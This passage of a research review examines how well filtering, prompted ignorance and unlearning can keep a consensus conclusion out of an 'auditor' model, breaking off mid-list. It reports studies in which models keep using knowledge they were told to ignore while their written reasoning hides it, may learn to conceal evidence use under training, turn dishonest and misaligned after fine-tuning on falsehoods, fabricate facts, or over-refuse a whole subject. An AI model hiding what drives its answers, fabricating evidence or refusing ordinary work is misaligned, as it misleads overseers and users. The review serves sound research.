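Developers might consider suppression during pretraining for an auditor because it delayed relearning so much. It was also more effective in larger models. Compared with filtering alone, it tripled the number of tokens needed to relearn in the smallest models, which had 113 million weights, and multiplied the number by 20 in the largest.

But suppression would ruin an auditor that has to read medical evidence. In the largest models, it raised the loss on PubMed by about 8, which makes the words of medical papers roughly 3,000 times less probable. Limiting suppression to sentences that state the ulcer doctrine would avoid most of this damage, but the auditor would then learn throughout pretraining that those sentences are improbable. This would be an overcorrection, and it would be harder to repair because the method is durable.

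O'Brien and colleagues also tested adding false information to the filtered data. A language model rewrote the hazardous-biology papers in two ways, one with errors that only an expert would notice and one that turned much of the content into nonsense about cells. The researchers mixed the rewritten papers into the final phase of pretraining. These papers gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions. The method has a further drawback for an auditor, which would have to weigh real evidence after training on invented findings.

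### Using evidence from the prompt

To measure how well filtered models use information from their prompt, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 papers on hazardous biology and had a language model write a difficult multiple-choice question about each, answerable from the abstract. They then tested their models on the questions with and without the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered model did little better than guessing without the text. When given the text, it came close to the unfiltered model but remained slightly behind. The researchers suggest that the best results may require both the text and some knowledge of the subject.

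Models with circuit breaking, by contrast, often failed to find the answer even when given the abstract, because the method disrupts how they process any text on the subject. An auditor with this safeguard might be unable to use its own evidence. Fine-tuning removed this protection as well, and afterwards every model could use the abstracts.

Auditing a doctrine is much harder than finding an answer in an abstract, and Rathi and Radford found signs that filtering out a whole subject would make auditing harder still. They tested whether simple classifiers could sort medical texts from the activations of very small models (61 million weights). With the token-filtered models, the classifiers could still separate medical texts from others, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. An auditor without medical training might recognise that a biopsy report is medical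 but miss the detail that decides the case. A model would lose less of this understanding if developers removed only the conclusion and kept the rest of medicine.

A conclusion that enters through the prompt is at least easy to remove. It does not change the auditor's weights, so the developers can delete the review article that states it and start a new session. If the conclusion enters through fine-tuning, they have to go back to a copy of the model saved before that training.

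They can also reveal the conclusion on purpose. An auditor could first give its verdict on the evidence alone, then read the profession's arguments and say whether those arguments change its verdict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related use for filtered models, in which a company keeps hazardous knowledge in a separate database and lets the model consult it only for trusted users.

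## Does a model told to ignore an answer still reason from it?

A model told to ignore an answer usually still reasons from it, at least in part. Prompted ignorance, which means telling a model to reason as if it did not know something it knows, is the easiest way to withhold a conclusion. For example, a hospital could tell its auditor model to read biopsies as if nobody had ever blamed acid for ulcers. But the instruction does not change the model's weights, so the doctrine can still influence its judgement. In tests on forecasting questions, models given such an instruction rarely mentioned the knowledge they were told to ignore, yet they kept about half the advantage it gave them.

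People also have trouble ignoring an answer they already know. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the usual test of this hindsight bias. Participants estimate how likely each possible outcome of an event is, learn what happened, and then estimate again. They show the bias if their second estimate for the actual outcome is higher than their first. Courts rely on jurors to resist this kind of influence when a judge tells them to disregard evidence they have already heard. Language models are easier to study because we can tell from a model's training cutoff which outcomes it could have read about.

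### Forecasting the past

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' training data ended at different dates between April 2024 and January 2025. For 201 questions, the outcome came before the earliest of these dates, so every model had probably read about it. For the other 276, it came after the latest date, so no model could have. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, before any of the outcomes. If the instruction worked, the models should do about equally well on both groups.

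The study measured forecasts by their Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models' forecasts scored an average of 0.11 on the outcomes they could have read about and 0.24 on the others (lower is better). The instruction made their forecasts of the known outcomes worse, as it should, but closed only 48% of the gap.

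Three of the nine models were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) to write out their reasoning at length. Li and colleagues also had all nine models reason step by step, and used another language model to check this reasoning for references to anything after the permitted date. Its judgements on this point matched those of human checkers in 94% of a sample of 36. The table gives the results with the instruction in place.

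| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap, direct answers | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Remaining gap, step-by-step answers | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Written reasoning with no forbidden references | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Written reasoning without logical errors | 99.4% | 96.7% |

The reasoning models wrote slightly cleaner arguments but used more of the knowledge they were told to ignore. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards both obedient-looking reasoning and correct answers, so the models learn to justify an answer they already have. The study did not test this explanation, and these three models may simply have remembered more outcomes.

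In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare within a year and started from a rough estimate of 10–20%. Its final forecast was 4%, and there was no ceasefire. A forecaster who didn't know the outcome might also have ended up at 4%, so the leak can be identified only from the average over many questions.

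Written reasoning can hide other influences too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that changes its answer to match a misleading hint in the prompt, while its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. An ulcer auditor could likewise write a careful argument about stains and sample sizes but conclude "acid" whatever the biopsies showed.

Deleting forbidden statements from a model's reasoning may not help much. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' written reasoning into single claims and estimated how much each claim moved the forecast by showing the model different combinations of them. In three models instructed to use only information up to a permitted date, claims from after that date still carried between 1.0% and 5.2% of the total weight. Qwen3.5 had the highest share. Self-correction reduced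 it from 5.2% to 1.6%, but accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.9%. Either the deleted claims had mattered little, or the model kept using the knowledge without stating it. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures only the effect of written claims.

### Were the later questions harder?

The 52% figure is meaningful only if the two groups of questions were equally difficult, and Li and colleagues check this in three ways. One check uses human forecasters on Metaculus, who scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a gap of 0.011 that is far smaller than any in the table.

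But those people knew the latest news when they made their forecasts. A model that fully followed the instruction would have to forecast everything as if it were January 2023, and events in 2025 are harder to foresee from that date than events in 2023. So even that model would probably show some gap, and the human scores cannot show how large it would be.

Another check avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same questions, about events in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model had seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 compared with 0.21), so it was not the better forecaster in general. But the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so Li and colleagues go too far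 in calling the training dates the only difference.

The last check was for sudden changes in score. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 around September 2024, when its own training data ended, and DeepSeek's worsened by about 0.17 around January 2025. Harder questions should have made both models worse at the same time, so question difficulty can hardly explain this pattern, although it again comes from only two models.

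A model may also do better on earlier questions because it knows more about the period, even if it never read the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on events from after their training data ended, without telling them to ignore anything. Four of the five still did better on the earlier events, by 0.044 to 0.061. When the researchers scored all five on the same few months, the gaps nearly disappeared.

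Background knowledge of this kind may explain part of DeepSeek's advantage. But the model was told not to use anything it had learned about 2023 and 2024, including this background. An advantage from either source means it did not reason as if it were January 2023, so the main uncertainty is which forbidden knowledge it used.

### The same headlines with and without hindsight

The DatedGPT models, which have yearly cutoffs, avoid the problem of question difficulty because they rated the same news headlines. The 2024 model's ratings predicted share prices better than those of models without hindsight. To isolate what hindsight had added, Yan and colleagues split the 2024 model's rating into two parts:

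rating with hindsight = rating without hindsight + difference

If a model without hindsight rates a headline neutral (0) and the 2024 model rates it good (+1), the difference is +1. A difference one standard deviation larger was associated with a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher, which would not be expected if the differences were only noise. Yan and colleagues also simulated buying shares with good headlines and betting against those with bad ones. Hindsight raised the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to how much it varies, from 3.20 to 3.65.

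The effect was larger, at 0.401 percentage points, in a second family of models. A third family showed no significant effect, but its ratings had little connection with returns in the first place. The 2024 DatedGPT model also did slightly better than the earlier ones on general language tests, which may explain some of its advantage.

These models received no instruction to ignore anything, so the experiment measures the influence that such an instruction would have to suppress. An instruction may fail to suppress it, because an auditor reading a biopsy report may never think of the ulcer doctrine as something to ignore.

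### Conclusions that everyone repeats

The instruction in Li and colleagues' study closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that models learn widely covered events, such as elections, more deeply than business figures, and that this knowledge is harder to suppress. They did not measure coverage, so other differences between the subjects may also have contributed.

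Zhang and Stadie's experiments with planted outcomes support the link between repetition and influence. They trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with news-style articles about forecasting questions. The first copy's articles stated the outcomes, and the second's left them out. The number of articles per question varied at random. The first copy had no advantage on questions with no articles. One article improved its Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

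In a published pretraining experiment that has since been reanalysed, sixteen copies of a test question with its answer raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

They describe the influence with a simple formula:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the strength of the pull towards the remembered outcome. Suppose an honest forecaster would give an event a 40% chance, and it happens. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement from perfect memory. In general, the model gets w(2 − w) of that improvement, so even a weak memory can help a good deal.

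The formula gives a w of about 0.32 without the instruction and 0.15 with it, using the averages in Li and colleagues' study and assuming the same pull on every question. A forecast would then need to move only about one-seventh of the way towards the outcome for the model to keep half of its advantage.

A consensus conclusion such as the ulcer doctrine is repeated extremely often, so the 33% for geopolitics is probably a better guide to prompted ignorance in an auditor than the 91% for business, and the true figure could be lower still. However, none of these studies tested a doctrine, which differs from an election result in that the training data usually also contains arguments against it.

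The formula also implies that a given w moves the honest forecast more when that forecast is further from the remembered answer. If the evidence already favours acid, remembering the doctrine changes little, but if the evidence points to bacteria, remembering it can change the verdict. In the experiment with two copies, memory improved the score by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and by 0.010 on the easiest fifth, although w was smaller on the hardest. Memory helped because the remembered outcomes were true. A false consensus would do the most harm in the same kind of case, where an audit is most useful.

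### Better instructions

An instruction to ignore a fact works best when the question asks for that fact directly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models with three kinds of question. Told to answer from an earlier date, the models succeeded 82.5% of the time on direct facts, such as who was president, and 70.0% of the time on words whose meaning had changed. They succeeded only 19.2% of the time when a later event had affected the answer. A model reasoning from 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but the models tended to answer 2021, the year the games took place after the pandemic delay. An ulcer auditor told to ignore the doctrine could similarly avoid stating it and still recommend antacids.

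Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. The tasks differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding. A model can work out from the four-year cycle that the tester wants "2020", even if it has not set the pandemic aside. It can't work out a forecast this way, because nobody can say whether a forecaster without the knowledge would have chosen 4% or 15%, and an auditor's verdict is more like a forecast in this respect.

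Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the instruction by having the model first state in one sentence the date it must reason from, then recall relevant facts with their years. On a filtered set of the same indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it instead to "think step by step" lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the model recalled later events as it reasoned.

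Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" prevented more leaks of later knowledge than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that the instruction worked better before the question than after it. Even so, GPT-5.4 named the actual outcome in 49.6% of cases when the cutoff was one day before the event, and in 7.2% when it was 30 days before.

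Ding and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on critiques that explained which statements in an answer relied on information from after the cutoff date. In a model with 7 billion weights, the average rate of naming the actual outcome fell from 76.8% to 0.75%. But a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would sometimes predict it correctly, especially one day ahead. A rate so close to zero may mean that the model learned to decline such questions or avoid the true answer, which would be overcorrection in an auditor.

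Training a model not to cite leaked evidence could also teach it to hide its use of that evidence. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, had a model write several answers to each question and give a date for every piece of evidence. If any answer cited evidence from after the permitted date, training rewarded the model only for citing less of it. If none did, training rewarded accuracy.

One task was to rank five companies by their returns over a six-month period that included the start of the pandemic in 2020. Training reduced the share of forbidden claims from 12.7% to 2.4% in one model, which then scored 0.630 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The version without this training scored 0.497 on returns from after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie take the difference as evidence that the model was really predicting returns from permitted information. But the model may have remembered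 which companies did well and then found older evidence to support that ranking. The training would encourage this, because it penalises citing a remembered outcome but rewards getting the answer right.

Some models can follow a simpler restriction. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models played a character who could not hear or understand something another character said, so their replies were not supposed to use it. Most of the six proprietary models kept to this restriction. Eleven open-weight models used the forbidden content in most of their replies, even though most of them could correctly identify what the character perceived.

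In that test, the forbidden content was a specific passage in the prompt, so a model could identify what to leave out. An auditor would have to discount the doctrine's effect on everything it had learned about ulcers, without access to the conclusions it would otherwise have reached. The instruction would also have to specify what to ignore. A date can do that without revealing the answer, but "ignore the doctrine that acid causes ulcers" states the conclusion and may lead the auditor to infer that its users want a different one.

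## Does a conclusion trained out of a model still bias its reasoning?

A conclusion trained out of a model can probably still bias its reasoning, but the evidence is indirect. No published experiment appears to have compared how a language model that unlearned a conclusion and one never trained on it judge the same evidence. Researchers have mostly tested whether a model can still produce a fact it was trained to forget.

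The bias could take three forms. The doctrine might appear in the auditor's written reasoning but not in its verdict. It might appear in neither and still affect how the auditor weighs a biopsy report. Or the unlearning might go too far and bias the auditor against the doctrine.

### Reasoning that still contains the answer

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied the unlearning method RMU to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models' final answers to questions on hazardous subjects suggested that the unlearning had worked. But in an 8-billion-parameter model, 19.7% of the written reasoning still revealed relevant information. In one example, the reasoning contained a hint that option B was correct, but the final answer did not reveal this.

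The researchers had another language model sort the reasoning into four categories and counted only the first as successful unlearning. The ulcer examples are illustrations.

| What the reasoning contains | Ulcer example | Would it be a fault in an auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Remarks about the wording of the question | Yes, because the auditor has to discuss the evidence |
| Other knowledge that bears on the question | "High acidity alone can produce ulcers" | No |
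| Correct rejection of a wrong option | "Tight clothing is an unlikely cause" | No, if the evidence supports it |
| Support for the right answer | "Acid is the established cause" | Yes, if the auditor remembers this instead of working it out |

The 19.7% figure combines the last three rows, so it overstates the problem for an auditor, which should use relevant knowledge. It still shows that a clean final answer is poor evidence of clean reasoning.

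Unlearning also made the models worse at reasoning in general. On three sets of difficult mathematics and science problems, RMU lowered accuracy substantially and NPO reduced it to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore extended RMU into a method called R²MU, which also scrambles the model's activations for the reasoning and trains the model to preserve its activations on worked mathematics.

### Replacing or interrupting the reasoning

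In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) replace the unwanted reasoning with an invented alternative. They first ask the original model for a different answer to each question and reasoning that leads to it. Then, in repeated rounds, they collect the current model's responses and train it to prefer the invented ones to its own.

The method was tested on 260 questions about private details of public figures, with half the questions used as the forget set. Another model scored how much of the information in the forget set appeared in the reasoning, with higher scores meaning more leakage.

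| Method | Correct answers, forget set | Leakage in reasoning | Correct answers, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80% | 0.79 | 79% |
| Training only the answer to be a refusal | 5% | 0.64 | 10% |
| R²MU | 35% | 0.45 | 70% |
| CiPO | 32% | 0.44 | 81% |

The model in the second row almost never gave the forgotten answer, but most of the leakage in its reasoning remained. CiPO had the best balance of forgetting and retained knowledge, though the paper's abstract overstates the removal by describing it as complete.

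CiPO would be a poor choice for an auditor even if it removed every trace of the ulcer doctrine, because it would do so by training the auditor to argue for some other cause, such as cold weather. The auditor would then have a new conclusion that it had not reached from the evidence.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) interrupts the model's reasoning without changing its weights. A small classifier checks each sentence for forgotten information. At the first leak, a program cuts off the reasoning and inserts a short learned signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. In tests on invented authors, none of the final answers leaked, and the reasoning scored between 0.977 and 1 on a scale where 1 means no leakage. The model stayed coherent throughout, whereas R²MU made it produce repetitive or broken text on at least 95% of questions about the forgotten authors. R²MU did far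 less damage in the CiPO tests, so its effects seem to depend heavily on the model and settings.

REDaCT succeeds by making the model refuse, and a model that stops whenever it mentions acid cannot finish an audit. A developer could try steering it back to the evidence. But the doctrine would still be in the weights, and deleting sentences may not remove its influence on the model's reasoning.

### What a leak in the reasoning proves

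In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether a model's weights must still hold a fact that appears in its reasoning but not in its answer. They trained a model to recite the biographies of 60 invented authors in both its reasoning and its answers, then applied NPO to the answers alone. Given the first six tokens of a distinctive phrase from each biography, the model produced the whole phrase in 83% of its reasoning but only 60% of its answers.

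The researchers then replaced the reasoning with a short neutral sentence, such as "Completing a fact about" the author, without changing the weights. The phrase appeared in only 37% of answers, and in 20% when there was no reasoning. But when they repeated the experiment with a different random starting point, replacing the reasoning raised the figure to nearly 100%. How much a model seems to have retained can therefore depend on the text before the answer, even when the weights are the same, and the gap between reasoning and answer neither proves nor rules out a hidden memory.

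For an auditor, the source of a leak matters less than its effect on the verdict. If "acid is the established cause" appears in the model's reasoning, its verdict may build on that sentence, whether the sentence came from retained knowledge of the doctrine or from a habit of phrasing.

### Stating one answer and preferring another

A conclusion could also survive without appearing in any text. The most detailed evidence comes from training models on false statements, which differs from unlearning in general. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then gave wrong answers to new questions of the same kind, but when it had to choose from a list, it still gave the true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

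The training also affected the model's behaviour on unrelated questions. As the mathematics answers in the training data became more wrong, the share of harmful or otherwise "misaligned" responses rose from 4% to over 60%, with little loss of general ability. The model's activations on neutral questions moved most in the directions that the researchers associate with dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others), tendencies that would make an auditor unreliable on every subject.

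In a second experiment, they changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the original model clearly represented as true, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and trained a separate model on the false version of each. They then measured how much of the original belief remained, using a simple classifier that scores statements as true or false from the model's activations:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

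If the true statements average 2.0, the false ones average 0.5, and the spread is 1, the surviving belief is 1.5. A value near or below zero means the false version has replaced the true one.

Every model stated the falsehood, but those with more surviving belief misbehaved more, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The 0.96 excludes a fact about Pluto, on which the model misbehaved more than expected from its surviving belief.

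A correlation across so few falsehoods could have other causes, since some are more absurd than others. To hold the falsehood constant, the researchers produced two sets of training answers for each one. They instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false for the first set, and gave it a coherent story of a world in which the falsehood was true for the second. They removed the instructions and the story before training, so the new model learned only from questions and answers. The coherent story led to less misbehaviour for 11 of the 12 falsehoods on one set of questions and for all 12 on the other, although some of the differences were tiny.

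Developers who unlearn a conclusion by training on false answers face an awkward choice. An auditor that learns to say "cold weather causes ulcers" while still representing acid as the cause may become less honest in general. Training it on a coherent story about cold weather might avoid that, but only by making it believe a false theory of ulcers.

The results may not apply to gradient difference, NPO or RMU, which do not teach a replacement answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only one low-compute form of fine-tuning and did not test training a model to withhold information. They measured general misbehaviour, so the study doesn't show whether a surviving belief in the acid explanation would change how an auditor reads a biopsy report. It does show that what a model states can differ from what it represents as true, which makes such an effect plausible.

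### Facts with many connections

A consensus conclusion has links to a great deal of other knowledge, and those links affect what survives unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with facts about Harry Potter and about US senators, in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. They built a network for each subject by linking people, places and things that the source texts mention together. They then scored each question by the names it contains:

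connection score = sum over names of (number of mentions × 0.85^distance)

The distance is the number of links between a name and the nearest central figure in the network. A question that mentions Harry (distance 0) and a minor character two links away, once each, scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Before unlearning, models answered questions about better-connected facts more accurately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between connection score and accuracy. One unlearning method, which trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Another, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output elsewhere, reversed it to between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts tended to be harder to recall.

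Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to contain more connected names while asking for the same fact, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. In models unlearned with generic text, this raised the rate of correct answers from 11% to 69%. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, it lowered the rate from 13% to 4%. The added names are also clues, so inference may explain part of the increase, but it cannot explain the decrease.

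An audit file on ulcers would mention acid, antacids, the stomach lining and the nerve that controls acid secretion, often on the same page. Those words might bring the doctrine back just as the auditor begins work if the first kind of unlearning was used, whereas after the second kind they might suppress it most strongly when the auditor is reading the evidence for it. The researchers suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages them repeatedly.

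Whether a model recovers an unlearned conclusion can also depend on the language of the evidence. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model that had unlearned facts in English passed a standard test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian, and in Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when the same questions were in Hindi script. An auditor that had unlearned the ulcer doctrine from English textbooks might recover it when reading a Japanese case report.

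### The missing comparison

None of these experiments can show whether a model remembers a conclusion or works it out, because they lack a comparison with a model never trained on that conclusion. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained without some of TOFU's invented authors still answered many questions about them correctly, perhaps because the remaining authors were similar.

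Existing benchmarks mostly don't measure whether a removed conclusion still biases a model's reasoning. TOFU's original test compares how strongly unlearned and never-trained models favour correct answers over wrong ones, which tests recall. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later studies use TOFU without the never-trained model and count missing answers as success.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, compare their method with models never trained on the material to be removed. The method builds on their earlier correction, which uses two small models to adjust a large model's output, with α setting the strength of the adjustment. On two benchmarks, results across a wide range of settings were statistically indistinguishable from full retraining, and the best α was about 1.5. The benchmarks tested recall, copying of the original text and whether an outsider could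 detect what the model had trained on, but not whether the corrected model would interpret new evidence as a never-trained model would.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) offers an analogy from speech models that first learned one language, such as German, and then lost it while training on another. When they trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never encountered it. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had lost a different language, so the advantage did not come just from having learned two languages. Early training can therefore leave something useful behind after the skill is gone, but relearning a language is very different from judging a medical theory.

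The DatedGPT experiment came closest to measuring judgement, because its models rated the same headlines with and without hindsight. But Yan and colleagues did not make the 2024 model unlearn the later events and rate the headlines again, so nobody knows how much of hindsight's influence unlearning would remove.

### A bias against the conclusion

Merchant and Levy illustrate overcorrection with a model that has to unlearn the 2008 financial crisis so that it can make realistic decisions as of an earlier date. If forecasters at the time would have given a recession a 20% chance, the model should too, but a model that has unlearned too much might give it 5%.

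Overcorrection affects an audit differently from copying. In the illustrative calculation from the start, the consensus conclusion has a probability of 0.8, and an independent auditor agrees with 90% of true conclusions and 20% of false ones. Suppose the auditor now objects automatically in a fraction κ of cases and judges independently in the rest. The likelihood ratio of an objection is then

(κ + (1 − κ) × 0.1) / (κ + (1 − κ) × 0.8)

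| Share of automatic objections (κ) | Probability after agreement | Probability after an objection | Chance that the auditor objects to a true conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 55% |

Overcorrection makes objections less informative, just as copying makes agreement less informative. At κ = 0.5, the auditor would object to more than half of all true conclusions, and people who accepted every objection would abandon many of them.

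Overcorrection can look like thorough forgetting. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that a model that consistently ranks an answer last has not forgotten it, because reversing the ranking would recover the answer. They call this "anti-knowledge". Suppose an auditor model ranks acid, infection, stress, diet and cold weather as causes of ulcers. If it always puts acid below cold weather, it must still have information about acid, since ignorance would not produce such a consistent order.

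Their own method suppresses the words of the answer and separately trains the model to say that it doesn't know. In a model with 4 billion weights that processes images and text, it reduced multiple-choice accuracy on people the model was trained to forget from 49% to 1.7%, far below what guessing among a few options would normally achieve. The model may have declined to choose or learned to avoid the right answer, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. A score close to guessing would have been better evidence that the model didn't know the answers.

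### Does the model know that it doesn't know?

A model that has really lost a fact should be unsure about it. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested this for nine unlearning methods by adding "I don't know" as option E to multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or its variants, including NPO, often chose E, which looked like an honest admission of ignorance.

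The models had learned to avoid the letters A to D. They still chose E about as often when the researchers replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. When the extra option appeared at a random position instead, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather sentence 18%, both close to the 20% expected by chance.

The gradient-ascent models also gave nearly all their probability to a few words or symbols, some of them irrelevant, and almost none to the correct answer. An uncertain model spreads its probability over several answers, as a never-trained auditor might divide it between acid, infection and stress. If an auditor unlearned the doctrine through gradient ascent, its rejection of acid could sound confident without any evidence for it.

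Models trained to say "I don't know" refused open questions but still did well on multiple-choice questions, so the knowledge was still there despite the refusals. RMU removed more of the knowledge, but its models rarely said they didn't know something. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, one made up a description of the drug. A model that does this while working as an auditor could invent the evidence it is supposed to assess.

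Gu and colleagues added a step called ReVa to try to make RMU models more honest. It moves the model's activations for forgotten material towards those it has when declining to answer, instead of towards a random target. The next table shows how often models refused a question and how often they refused again when asked a follow-up.

| Method | Refused the first time | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
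| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa made the refusals more stable, but an auditor's answer should depend on the evidence it has seen. Before it sees any, "I don't know what causes ulcers" is a good answer. After it has read the biopsy reports and Dragstedt's experiments, it should say how strongly they support each cause. A model trained to decline whenever the subject is ulcers would still say that it doesn't know.

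## How can one test whether an auditor is free of the conclusion?

No existing test can show on its own that an auditor is free of a conclusion. Most tests check a model's answers, probabilities or activations for the conclusion itself, so they could miss a bias in how the model weighs evidence. A more direct test would give the same evidence to the auditor and to a model never trained on the conclusion, then compare their verdicts. Small models would be enough for a first version.

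### Matching a never-trained model's uncertainty

Sun and colleagues judge unlearning by entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum is over the answers, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one answer and 1.61 if it gives five answers equal probability. By this criterion, an unlearned model should have the same entropy as a model trained without the fact.

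Entropy does not depend on which answer gets which probability. If a never-trained auditor gives acid a probability of 0.5, infection 0.3 and stress 0.2, its entropy is 1.03. An unlearned auditor that gives acid 0.2, infection 0.3 and stress 0.5 has the same entropy but is biased against the doctrine. Developers can detect this bias by comparing the two auditors' probabilities for each answer.

A tester would also need the never-trained model. Sun and colleagues did not build one, and instead compared their unlearned model with random guessing. On yes-or-no questions about people it was supposed to have forgotten, its entropy was about 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69. Yet it answered yes to 78% of the questions where yes was correct, and to between 58% and 75% of those where no was correct, depending on the set of questions. The difference could be due to leftover knowledge, to sensible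 guessing, since a name can suggest a nationality, or to chance, since yes was correct for only 23 questions. A never-trained model would have helped separate these explanations.

The choice of questions also matters. One older unlearning method trains the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the name of the person to be forgotten. The resulting model answered yes to every question about that person, whether or not yes was correct. An auditor that did the same would seem to remember the doctrine perfectly if testers asked only whether acid causes ulcers, so they should also ask whether cold weather or tight clothing does.

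### Comparison with exactly retrained models

In *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, Ye (2026) could build the never-trained models because the study's forecasters took only 3–18 minutes to retrain. The forecasters ranked the shares in the S&P 500 by how much their prices would vary over the next five days. Ye made 3,200 pairs of models. In each pair, one model was trained on five years of data and the other was retrained without part of it, usually one calendar year.

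In one such pair, the model that never trained on 2020 still ranked that year's shares well. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.51 with the true ones, compared with 0.55 for the model that had trained on 2020, so most of the second model's skill had come from other years. One unlearning method pushes a model's predictions for the forgotten year towards random noise, which is the wrong target if a model that never trained on that year can predict it. At its strongest settings, the method also reduced the correlation on a later test year from 0.49 to 0.42.

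Ye scores unlearning by how much of the distance to the never-trained model it covers:

closure = (unlearned model's error − original model's error) / (never-trained model's error − original model's error)

The errors are those on the deleted data. A closure of 1 means the error matches the never-trained model's, and anything higher means unlearning has gone too far. Ye tried four unlearning methods on three kinds of forecaster, and only one of the twelve combinations stayed close to 1 in all four time periods, with values from 0.74 to 1.18. That result was partly luck, because the method raises the error towards a fixed threshold that happened to lie near the right value for this kind of forecaster. A method that works on one auditor may therefore fail on another, and a developer can't tell without a never-trained model for comparison.

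A finding of no difference can also mislead. Ye compared models trained on all the data with models retrained without one year of it. Ye trained each pair ten times from different random starting points and measured how far apart the two groups were, relative to the variation within each group. In 17% of comparisons the groups were less than two standard deviations apart, because the original model had memorised little from the deleted year. If an unlearned auditor and a never-trained one agree, developers should therefore check that the unlearned auditor's verdicts differed from the never-trained one's before unlearning, since otherwise there was no effect for the test to detect.

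Ye also lists the ways a forbidden year can affect a forecaster. The last, decisions about the model's design, is easy to overlook in an auditor. If developers who accept the ulcer doctrine discard every version whose answers cast doubt on it, the doctrine will affect the never-trained model as well, and comparing that model with the unlearned one won't reveal the effect.

### Reading knowledge that a model does not reveal

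Police sometimes test suspects by showing them the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looking for a stronger reaction to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* applies this idea to a model's activations in three steps:

1. Give the model multiple-choice questions that it can answer, and record its activations at the last token of each option.
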